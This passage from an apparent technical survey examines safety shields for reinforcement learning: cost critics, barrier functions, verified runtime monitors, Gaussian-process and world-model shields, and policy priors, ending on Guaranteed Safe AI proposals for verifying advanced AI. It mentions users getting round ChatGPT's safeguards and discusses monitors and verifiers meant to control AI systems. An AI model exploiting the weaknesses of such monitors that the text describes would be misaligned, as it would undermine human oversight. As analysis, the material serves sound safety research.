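This holds regardless of what the agent has learned about reward, so it also applies to an untrained agent, with the critic's Δ at that point.

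With an exact critic, the cost of a step plus the discounted average of the next budget equals y(a). An inexact critic can be off by up to Δ for the action just taken and by up to another Δ for the states that follow. Each step can therefore add as much as 2Δ of excess budget, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most 2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, this slack is 10. The budget in the experiments was 10 on four tasks and 5 on two, so the theorem would allow twice the budget on the first four and three times the budget on the other two. However, the experiments used a discount factor of 0.995 for costs, which doubles the slack to 20. Reducing the slack to 1 would require a Δ of 0.0025. The cost per step is at most 1, so the true values can lie between 0 and 200, and the critic would have to be accurate to within 1/80,000 of that range in every state.

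A designer could start with a smaller budget to make room for the slack, and ProSh includes a margin for this purpose. But the designer needs Δ to choose the margin, and calculating Δ requires the true values Q*, which the designer doesn't have. Δ is also a worst case over all states, so a large error in a state the agent never reaches makes the bound useless, even though the error does no harm.

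Errors at the doorway do matter. If the critic estimates the cost of pushing at 0.4 instead of 1, the shield lets the robot push through half the crowds, and the expected cost rises to 0.25, which is over budget. If the estimate is 0.2 or less, the robot always pushes, at an expected cost of 0.5. Overestimates can also be unsafe. If the critic wrongly estimates the cost of turning back at 0.3 while its estimate for the hall stays at 0, the robot arrives at the crowd with a budget of 0.5 instead of 0.2 and pushes 29% of the time instead of 20%.

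### Exploration and the error of the critic

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list three settings in which Δ shrinks to zero: Q-learning with a table and enough exploration, very large neural networks under certain training conditions, and regression on a growing data set. In the last case, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, so reducing it from 0.05 to 0.0025 takes 400 times as much data. The data must also cover every action, including the dangerous ones that a working shield keeps the agent from taking.

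To improve the critic, ProSh mixes ordinary episodes with hybrid ones, where the agent follows its shielded policy up to a random step and the backup policy after that. This provides data on what the backup policy costs from the states the agent visits, but not on actions that neither policy takes. Those have to come from random exploration, which adds a term of its own to the bound. If the agent takes an unshielded random action with probability ξ at each step, and costs are at most 1 per step, the expected cost can rise by up to

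ξ / ( (1 − γ) · (1 − (1 − ξ)γ) )

With γ = 0.995 and ξ = 0.01, this is about 134. To keep it below a budget of 10, the agent could explore in at most about one step in 3,800, even with a perfect critic. The actual program adds random noise to every action during training, which amounts to ξ = 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the training runs, and any safety during them is an experimental finding.

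Learned critics also tend to underestimate cost, which is the dangerous direction. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to the update's use of the minimum cost estimate. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the smaller of the two is 0.5 in three cases out of four and 1.5 in the fourth, so it averages 0.75. The update then passes this low value back to earlier states. Gao and colleagues found that, in several environments, the critics of two well-known algorithms consistently underestimated the cost when compared with the average over 1,000 episodes. The agent then picks actions with a high reward and an underestimated cost, and breaks the cost limit.

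To counter the bias toward low cost estimates, MICE stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced violations during training at a similar reward. However, MICE can raise the estimates only near dangers the agent has already encountered. ProSh trains two networks and combines their estimates in a way meant to reduce the bias. But the formula, as printed in the paper, gives a weight of 7/8 to the lower estimate, which is the less cautious one when estimating a cost.

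### A guarantee in the limit

The guarantee for the model-free mode of *RECREG* has no error term, but it holds only in the limit. This mode learns a backup policy that minimizes the probability of a violation, and a critic that estimates the probability of a violation within H steps if the agent takes a given action and then follows the backup policy. The shield allows the action if this estimate is below the current step's share of the total allowed risk. An earlier method, Recovery RL, evaluates an action based on what the shielded agent would do next, and can therefore block an action from which the backup policy would have recovered.

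*RECREG* proves that, with probability 1, the shield eventually stops making mistakes. The proof assumes that any unacceptable risk shows up within H steps, as when a submarine fails to surface and runs out of oxygen. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with the purpose of a shield. The backup policy's cost estimates start at zero in the proof, so at first nothing looks dangerous. In tests on small environments, RECREG reached the required level of safety in almost all cases, but this was measured over the last 100 episodes of training, when most of the learning was over.

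### Tests on simulated robots

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built for comparing safe learning algorithms. In the two velocity tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a legged robot should move fast but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, a simple "Point" robot or a wheeled "Car" drives in a circle and must not cross a boundary. In the Goal tasks, the same robots must reach a target while avoiding hazards.

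The comparison included five other algorithms:

- TD3-Lagrangian weighs cost against reward with a Lagrange multiplier λ.
- PID-Lagrangian adjusts λ with the kind of feedback controller used in thermostats, which reduces the swings above and below the budget.
- CPO (constrained policy optimization) changes the policy only slightly in each update and uses a local approximation to predict the effect on cost. The approximation is sometimes poor enough to produce a bad update.
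- FOCOPS solves a similar problem with simpler calculations and then fits the neural network to the solution.
- PPO-Saute adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward according to it, with the aim of keeping every single run within budget. At the doorway, this would rule out pushing altogether, because one push costs 1 and the budget is 0.2.

Each algorithm ran three times per task, typically for a million steps. The table describes the outcome for ProSh.

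| Task | Budget | Cost under ProSh | Reward under ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | within budget throughout | higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper | 10 | within budget throughout | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Saute |
| Point Circle | 10 | within budget after a few steps | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
| Car Circle | 10 | within budget after a few steps | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
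| Point Goal | 5 | within budget on average, with some violations | lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
| Car Goal | 5 | within budget on average, with some violations | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |

PPO-Saute was the only other algorithm that was consistently safe, but it earned almost no reward on the Goal tasks. CPO and FOCOPS went over budget on all six tasks. The two Lagrangian methods did too, except on HalfCheetah, where PID-Lagrangian did about as well as ProSh.

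This is encouraging, but three runs per task are few. The other algorithms also used a software library's default settings, while ProSh's learning rates differed from task to task. In Ji and colleagues' own tests on the same kinds of task, results for these methods varied a lot. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the reward as a fraction of an unconstrained PPO agent's, and the second is the cost as a fraction of the limit of 25, so a second number above 1 is a violation. In some cells, the constrained agent earned more reward than the unconstrained one.

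| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.12 |
| Hopper | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.30 |
| Point Circle | 0.86 / 0.93 | 1.72 / 2.09 | 1.69 / 1.74 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Car Circle | 0.81 / 0.82 | 1.61 / 1.79 | 1.67 / 3.13 | 0.84 / 1.12 |
| Point Goal | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.31 / 1.05 | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.56 / 1.32 |
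| Car Goal | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.03 / 2.47 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.52 / 0.93 |

All four methods stayed within the cost limit on the velocity tasks. CPO and FOCOPS failed on those tasks in the ProSh experiments, which set a stricter limit. On the Circle and Goal tasks, where the layout is random, the four methods stayed within the limit in only 5 of 16 cases. Three of those five were PPO-Lagrangian, which the ProSh experiments did not include, but its cost fluctuated around the limit during training more than CPO's did.

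### Margins and calibration

Several methods from 2026 make some allowance for errors in the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic whose sign predicts whether the robot will stay safe for the next H steps. A shield then changes the agent's action as little as possible to keep the prediction safe by a fixed margin. The margin protects only where it exceeds the critic's error. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each action's estimated cost with the remaining budget, as ProSh does, but makes high-cost actions less likely instead of blocking them. The paper describes the result as "a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate", which also describes every shield in this family whose critic has an unknown error.

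The critic's task is easier when it has fewer decisions to evaluate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shield that checks only one or a few steps ahead and needs no complete model. It then trains a critic on the shield's one-step signals to estimate the probability that the agent will safely complete a whole option, a course of action lasting many steps. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with the step-by-step shield, and the agent did equally well at its task.

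Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can measure a critic's error without any assumption about how the critic works. The designer collects states whose true values are known and records how far off each prediction is. If the 951st smallest of 1,000 such errors is 0.05, then the true value of a new state is within 0.05 of the prediction with probability at least 95%. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) explains that this guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new state comes from the same source as the 1,000 old ones.

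This 0.05 can't replace Δ in the ProSh theorem, because Δ covers every state and the conformal guarantee leaves out 5% of them. That is about five steps in a run of 100, and they may include the most dangerous ones. Exchangeability also fails while the agent is learning, because its policy keeps changing and it favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Adaptive versions recalculate the margin as new errors come in, but a cost critic's error is known only after the agent has incurred the cost.

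The guarantee also depends on which error the calibration controls. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) studies robots controlled by large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. A critic predicts the robot's chance of success, and the system stops the robot if that chance falls below a threshold. The conformal procedure sets this threshold using only successful runs, so it limits how often the system stops a run that would have succeeded, but not how often the system lets a failing run continue.

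A designer who needs a guarantee for a finished policy can freeze the policy and measure its cost directly, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the critic's error. If the discounted cost of an episode can be anywhere from 0 to 200, as in the ProSh experiments, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60,000 test episodes to show with 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 1 above the measured average. The robot has to run all of these episodes without a guarantee that the policy is safe.

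## Continuous control with partial knowledge of the physics

A cost critic does not use physics, but the designers of cars and robots usually know a good deal about how their machines move. For example, they know that brakes slow a car, though perhaps not by how much on a wet road. A control engineer who has exact equations of motion can prove a controller safe. Several methods are designed to keep part of such a proof when the equations are incomplete.

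### Safety proofs from the equations of motion

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. It is d metres away, its speed is v, and its brakes can take off B metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, so its safety margin is

h = d − v²/(2B)

As long as h is not negative, the car can still stop in time. A control barrier function is a function of this kind: it is non-negative only in safe states, and wherever it is non-negative, some action keeps it so. A safety filter built on h lets the agent choose any acceleration a that does not use up the margin too fast:

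rate of change of h ≥ −κ · h

The designer picks the constant κ. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never drops below zero. For the car, h changes at the rate −v · (1 + a/B), and the condition becomes

a ≤ B · (κ·h/v − 1)

With B = 5, κ = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may hold its speed 20 metres from the wall. At 15 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. If the agent selects an acceleration above the limit, the filter substitutes the closest permitted value.

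School physics is enough to find h for this car. For a more complicated machine, reachability analysis can compute the safe region numerically. Like the algorithm for classical shields, it works backwards from the unsafe states and assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. The states that remain form the largest possible safe region. The usual version for continuous motion is Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 grid cells, one with four has 100 million, and one with eleven has 10²².

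Both calculations use the equations at every step. If the road is wet and B is really 4, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A filter that uses B = 5 still allows that speed 10 metres from the wall, and the car then hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

### Verified models and runtime monitors

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, which needs no grid. The paper models the machine as a short program that repeats two steps: the controller picks a permitted action, then differential equations describe the motion until the next decision. KeYmaera X checks a proof that no number of repetitions leads to an unsafe state. The proof treats speeds, distances and brake strengths as symbols, so it covers all their values.

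The example is adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the one ahead. Suppose the gap is 10 metres and shrinking at 4 m/s, the controller decides once per second, and braking can reduce the closing speed by 5 m/s each second. If the follower accelerates and adds 2 m/s to the closing speed, one second later the gap is 5 metres and the closing speed is 6 m/s. Braking until the gap stops shrinking then takes 6²/(2·5) = 3.6 metres, which is less than 5, so the proof permits the acceleration. If the gap had started at 8 metres, only 3 metres would be left after accelerating, so the follower would have to brake instead.

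A companion tool, ModelPlex, turns the proved model into two tests that run during operation. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action, and the model monitor checks whether the last observed movement fits the equations. The agent can use any learning algorithm, as long as it chooses among the permitted actions. If the equations describe the real environment accurately, every state the agent reaches is safe, from the first step of training.

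When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent may take any action. The proof then doesn't establish which actions are safe, so Fulton and Platzer see no justification for blocking any of them. They call the method Justified Speculative Control. Classical shields behave the same way once the environment does something their abstraction rules out.

Fulton and Platzer trained a Q-learning agent for 100,000 steps in a simulation of the cruise control, with and without the monitors. They then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states where a crash was avoidable.

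| Training | Crashed | Lost the car in front | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the policy lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Braking is always permitted, so an agent that has learned very little can stay safe by braking too much. This agent had fewer than eight training steps per starting state.

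In another test, the simulator violated the model by moving the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. After 100,000 training steps, the agent with monitors crashed from 5 starting states, while the agent without them crashed from 10,561. No theorem covers this case. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations that fit the model. With the largest disturbance, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash only from 41 to 34.

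### Several candidate models

A single wrong equation ends that guarantee. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer therefore prepare several models in advance, each with its own proof and monitors. At every step, the program

1. discards each candidate that the last observed movement contradicts,
2. permits only the actions that are safe under all remaining candidates, and
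3. lets the learning algorithm choose one of them.

Suppose the designer of the car in front of the wall thinks that B is 5, 4 or 3 m/s², depending on the road. At 10 m/s, the stopping distances are 10, 12.5 and 16.7 metres, so at first the car has to allow for 16.7. It then brakes fully for one second and slows by 4 m/s. Only B = 4 fits, so from then on the car can plan with the shorter stopping distance. Ruling out a candidate in this way may allow the agent more actions and never allows it fewer.

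One version of the algorithm speeds this up by sometimes choosing an action for which the candidates predict different outcomes, provided the action is safe under all of them. If such an action exists in every state for a given false candidate, the probability that this candidate remains goes to zero.

The safety theorem mainly requires that one of the candidates be accurate. Suppose the road is icy and B is really 2.5, so the car needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. All three candidates allow that speed 16.7 metres from the wall. The first braking contradicts all of them, but the car is already too close to stop and hits the wall at about 4 m/s. The algorithm as printed also stops restricting the car's actions at this point, because with no candidates left, every action counts as safe under all of them.

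The method also assumes that every state has at least one action that is safe under all remaining candidates. Kosoy's two environments violate this assumption at the first step. Each action is the trap in one of them, so the program would permit neither.

Fulton and Platzer wrote a library of changes that produce candidates by altering a model and its proof together. One inserts measured values for unknown constants, another adds a disturbance to the equations, and a third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The most ambitious change searches for linear equations that fit the data from earlier runs, then computes a controller and proves it safe for those equations. This proof is as rigorous as the others, but only the data support the equations it relies on.

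Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a cruise control that multiplied every acceleration by an unknown factor, which changed from episode to episode. The agent never crashed in 1,000 training episodes, while Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times and earned less reward. A second simulation took a car through an intersection with another car and then past a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. In this simulation, the program restored the full list of candidate models at the start of each stage. The results match the theorem's predictions for cases where the list contains the correct model. They don't measure how often a designer's list would contain it, which is probably the harder question for open roads. The tested code was also unverified, since Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand.

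### A backup controller and Gaussian processes

A designer who cannot list the possible equations may still know that the motion is smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses this assumption to predict the next state from recorded examples. It also gives a margin of error, which is small near the examples and large far from them.

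Goodall and Belardinelli build a shield on such predictions. The designer has to supply a backup controller and a region in which this controller keeps the system indefinitely, despite disturbances and sensor noise. The size of the noise and the limits of the disturbances must also be known, and the system has to start inside the region. Before each action, the shield makes a forecast:

1. The Gaussian processes, one for each state variable, predict where the agent's action leads and where the backup controller would take the system over the next N steps.
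2. For each of these steps, the program calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a probability of, say, 99.99%.
3. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the backup controller's region, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The agent can therefore leave the region, but only to states from which the backup controller can bring it back. If a check fails, the agent can still take the return route from the previous check. An error probability of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.02 over an episode of 200 steps and 0.1 over one of 1,000, so Goodall and Belardinelli list guaranteed safety probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 for most tasks.

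A formula gives the ellipsoids, so a stricter tolerance takes no extra computing time. Sampling instead would require about 46,000 simulated futures per check to establish a risk of at most 0.0001 with 99% confidence. Even with the formula, looking 100 steps ahead took 6.5 seconds in a cart-pole test with four state variables, which is too slow to keep a real pole balanced.

The theorem assumes that the margins of error are correct with high probability, and that the predictions stay Gaussian even several steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the second assumption with 5,000 samples per step. The predictions mostly passed in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but in the tasks with obstacles they failed at almost every step after the tenth. Neither result is much evidence about the risk that matters, because an event with probability 0.0001 occurs on average only 0.5 times in 5,000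 samples.

The printed formula for the ellipsoids also wrongly sets their size by the rule for a single variable, with a default of 3.82 standard deviations for 99.99%. With four variables, a Gaussian ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.4% of the probability. The remaining 0.6% per step adds up to more than 100% over 200 steps, which leaves no guarantee. In practice the risk is probably much lower, since the chance of crossing any one flat boundary at a given step is still below 0.0001. An ellipsoid of 4.85 standard deviations would repair the argument but make the shield more cautious.

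The agent improves its policy on 16-step runs simulated with the same Gaussian processes. These runs don't use the shield, but only the shielded policy controls the real system.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the method with four others on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. Model predictive shielding (MPS) and an extension of it, dynamic MPS, also rely on a backup controller, but they were given the exact equations and faced no disturbances. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained learning algorithms from the tests of cost critics, used no information about the dynamics. The table gives the average reward at the end of training for five of the tasks, with the percentage of safe episodes in brackets where it was below 100%.

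| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting the wall behind | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Reach a target behind one obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Reach a target behind two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
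| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The three shields were safe in every episode at the end of training. The Gaussian-process shield did as well as the two that used the known equations, except on the moving cart, where all three earned far less reward than the unsafe methods. Having the equations did not help MPS much, so most of that gap in reward seems to come from how conservative the shields are rather than from missing information about the dynamics.

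The agent violated its constraints early in training. The algorithm begins with random experience, and the Gaussian processes' margins of error were wrong while they had too little data. A user with a real machine would have to accept such violations or gather the first data more safely.

The result for the hopping robot is weaker than it looks. The robot has eleven state variables, and its backup controller could keep it upright only in a tiny region. The shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot stood still for 1,000 steps and collected one point for each. Even this region was tested rather than proved safe. The program enlarged it as long as 256 simulated runs stayed inside, and 256 runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.2%.

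For the cart, the hill and the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli used the true dynamics for both the backup controllers and their regions. The experiments therefore show that a shield can work with learned dynamics once someone who knows the equations has provided these controllers and regions. This matters less in the obstacle tasks, where the backup controller only has to brake, because a designer can know that braking stops a vehicle without knowing the exact stopping distance.

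### Sampling futures from a world model

A robot that steers by camera is harder to equip with a backup controller, because its input is an image rather than a short list of positions and speeds. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) use a neural network to learn the dynamics in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. This kind of network, called a world model, compresses the images seen so far into an internal state, then predicts how an action will change that state and what reward and cost will follow. They use DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a world model and trains the agent on that model's predictions.

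The shield, first published in 2023, samples many futures from the world model before each action. In each one, the agent continues with its current policy for a fixed number of steps. The action goes ahead if the share of futures without a violation is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the accepted risk of a violation and ε is an allowance for estimation error. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over, which is also trained inside the world model to avoid unsafe states. The designer supplies only the signal that marks a state as unsafe, not equations or a controller.

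With the true dynamics, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 185 futures are enough to estimate the risk to within ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. With a learned model, the estimate has two sources of error, the limited number of samples and the model itself, and the proof allots ε/2 to each. The sampling part then needs four times as many futures, or 738. For the model part, let n be the number of steps the shield looks ahead. As with any wrong model, errors add up from step to step, so the probabilities that the model assigns to the next state may be off by at most

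ε / (2n)

in every state. Looking 20 steps ahead with ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0025 per step.

More samples cannot compensate for a worse model. They make the estimate of risk under the model more precise, but they don't correct the model's errors about the real world. If the network was never trained on ice and predicts a dry floor everywhere, a million sampled futures will all be safe. The theorem excludes this case because it measures model error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite when a model rules out something that can happen.

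The shield becomes impractical under strict safety requirements. A risk limit of 1% would require an ε of 0.005, so the shield would have to sample about 295,000 futures before each action, and the model's error would have to stay below 0.000125 per step.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong and may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states may be enough. But a working shield keeps the agent away from those states, so the model gets little data there. DreamerV3's training also reduces the average prediction error over recorded experience, which does not limit the error in any one state. And when the shield intervenes, safety depends on the backup policy, which is untrained at the start.

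Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on three Goal tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, with 64-by-64-pixel images as the robot's input. At first the agent kept heading for the goal through a hazard, the shield kept braking, and the robot made no progress. They solved this by also penalising the agent for predicted costs. For comparison, they trained DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty instead of a shield. The table gives averages over five runs.

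| Task and training length | Reward with shield | Reward without | Violations with shield | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course, 1 million frames | 17.3 | 19.2 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| Point robot, harder course, 1.5 million frames | 10.6 | 15.8 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| Car robot, easier course, 1 million frames | 8.9 | 11.2 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

The shield reduced violations during training by 43% to 63% but also lowered reward. Thousands of violations remained, roughly one or two per hundred frames.

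In a longer test of 10 million frames on the easier course, the simple penalty became unstable. Two refinements were more stable. One gives less weight to the reward of actions that make a violation more likely, and the other gives less weight to simulated runs that end in a violation. Both earned nearly as much reward as the agent without a shield, with fewer than half its violations.

### A conservative policy as the starting point

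A designer may have a safe but mediocre policy, trained in a rough simulator or from old recordings, instead of a backup controller with a proven region. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a policy, called the prior. Its algorithm, SOOPER, aims to keep the expected discounted cost of every episode within a budget d while the agent learns to outperform the prior. Theories of regret in constrained MDPs also use a safe starting policy, but mostly for finite, tabular problems, whereas SOOPER applies the idea to continuous control.

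The algorithm learns a model of the dynamics with a measure of its own uncertainty. From this it computes a cautious estimate Q(s, a) of the cost of taking action a and following the prior from then on. At each simulated step it adds a penalty in proportion to the model's uncertainty, so unfamiliar territory looks expensive. During a real episode, the agent may take its own action at step t only if

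cost so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking that action and then letting the prior finish the episode. If the total is within budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 6, and discounting is negligible. The agent can take an action with an estimate of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5. Whenever the agent hands over control, the prior can be expected to finish the episode within budget, because the previous check included the cost of doing so.

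The agent plans in the learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. It thus learns to stay clear of the limit wherever it can earn more by itself, and the program needs no Lagrange multiplier. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to collect data that will later make the cost estimates less cautious.

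Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability every training episode stays within the budget, in the sense of expected cost. They also bound the regret over N episodes by a multiple of

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and grows with the amount of data. The bound is useful only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics.

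The method assumes smooth dynamics with known constants and Gaussian noise. The prior must respect the budget under every initially plausible model, and from every state it must be at least as safe as the best policy. The model must be calibrated, meaning that the truth always lies within its stated uncertainty. In the experiments, the uncertainty is the disagreement among a group of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this measure reliable, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

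The penalty in the theorem is also far too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a confidence factor β of at least 1, the penalty is at least 2,970 times the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 3 to the estimated cost of every step. In the experiments, the size of the penalty is an adjustable setting. On a cart-pole swing-up task, larger values made the agent keep to its cost budget more reliably with little loss of reward.

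Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulators with altered dynamics, then continued training with the correct dynamics, on five tasks with five runs each. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method that also falls back on a safe policy, and with two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs, CRPO and a primal-dual method, all starting from the same priors. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task, and none of the others earned clearly more reward without exceeding the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the cart's controller received only camera images, and when the prior came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

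Wendl and colleagues ran two further tests of what the prior contributes. In the first, they halved the size of the goal that a robot had to find. Agents that learned their policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior's policy but used a simple braking routine as its backup stayed safe, though it learned more slowly than SOOPER. In the second test, simulated episodes no longer ended when the prior took over, and the agent never learned to avoid such situations and kept incurring high costs.

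The most convincing evidence comes from a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without touching them, with 60 control decisions per second. In five runs with a prior from a simple physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. It also succeeded with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. But the limit applies to the average cost, so a single run may still hit a tyre. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

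### Requirements before the first action

The methods differ most in what the designer has to have ready before the machine moves.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What follows if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verified candidate models | Equations and a proof for each candidate, one of them accurate | No violation at any time |
| Gaussian-process shield | A backup controller, a region it keeps safe, limits on noise and disturbances, smooth dynamics | A bounded probability of violation, once the predictions are calibrated |
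| World-model shield | A signal that marks unsafe states | A bounded risk over the look-ahead, once the model is accurate everywhere and the backup policy works |
| Policy prior | A policy that respects the budget under every plausible model, smooth dynamics with known constants, a calibrated model | Expected cost within the budget in every episode |

Only the world-model shield starts without knowledge of the dynamics, and its guarantee does not cover the period in which the model is still poor. The other three need a proof, a controller or a policy, which someone usually has to derive from equations or a simulator. The methods differ in how accurate that source must be. For the Gaussian-process shield, Goodall and Belardinelli used the true dynamics to build the harder backup controllers, whereas Wendl and colleagues took their priors from simulators that were either deliberately inaccurate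 or too simple. The experiments by Wendl and colleagues therefore test partial knowledge better, though the guarantee they test is weaker.

For a car with unknown tyre grip, the equations are known except for one constant, so a list of verified candidates is a natural choice, provided it covers grip as low as that on black ice. For a legged robot, even a simulator with exact physics did not produce a backup controller that could do more than stand still. A policy trained in a rough simulator may be the only safe starting point for such a robot, and someone has to decide how far the simulator could be from the real physics before the robot starts moving.

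## The world model in proposals for provably safe advanced AI

A race car moves in a world whose physics engineers can largely write down. Some researchers want comparable proofs for AI systems far more capable than a driving policy, whose actions could affect patients, power grids or whole economies. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers to supply a quantitative safety guarantee before deploying any system above some level of risk. They argue that testing alone does not provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

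The guarantee has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen in the world as a result of each output of the AI system.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The arrangement resembles a shield, with the world model serving as the safety abstraction. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier checks the system's proposed actions. Most of the difficulty is in the world model, because it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

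### Who builds the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write the model by hand where they know or control the environment, as they already do for some aircraft controllers. They doubt this will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In those cases a machine has to learn or write the model. A language model could, for example, write it as a probabilistic program, which human experts could then read and correct.

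They rank the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no world model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a proof that they are valid abstractions of the laws of physics.
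- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

DreamerV3, the learned simulator behind the world-model shield, would be at Level 1. One system can combine several levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

On errors in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues offer the same kind of bound as for a shield with a wrong transition model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

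(1 − ε)^n

A controller that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day. To be 99% sure of one safe day, its designer needs an ε of about one in 8.6 million, and the formula doesn't help show that ε is that small.

One proposal is to model people without probabilities. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever of these behaviours occur. A robust MDP treats uncertain transition probabilities in the same way.

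Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if sufficiently accurate models are possible, so either the danger is smaller than people fear or the modelling is feasible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof needs valid bounds for everything the system might be allowed to do, while a planner needs good predictions only for the course of action it has chosen and can correct them along the way. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

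### The first domains

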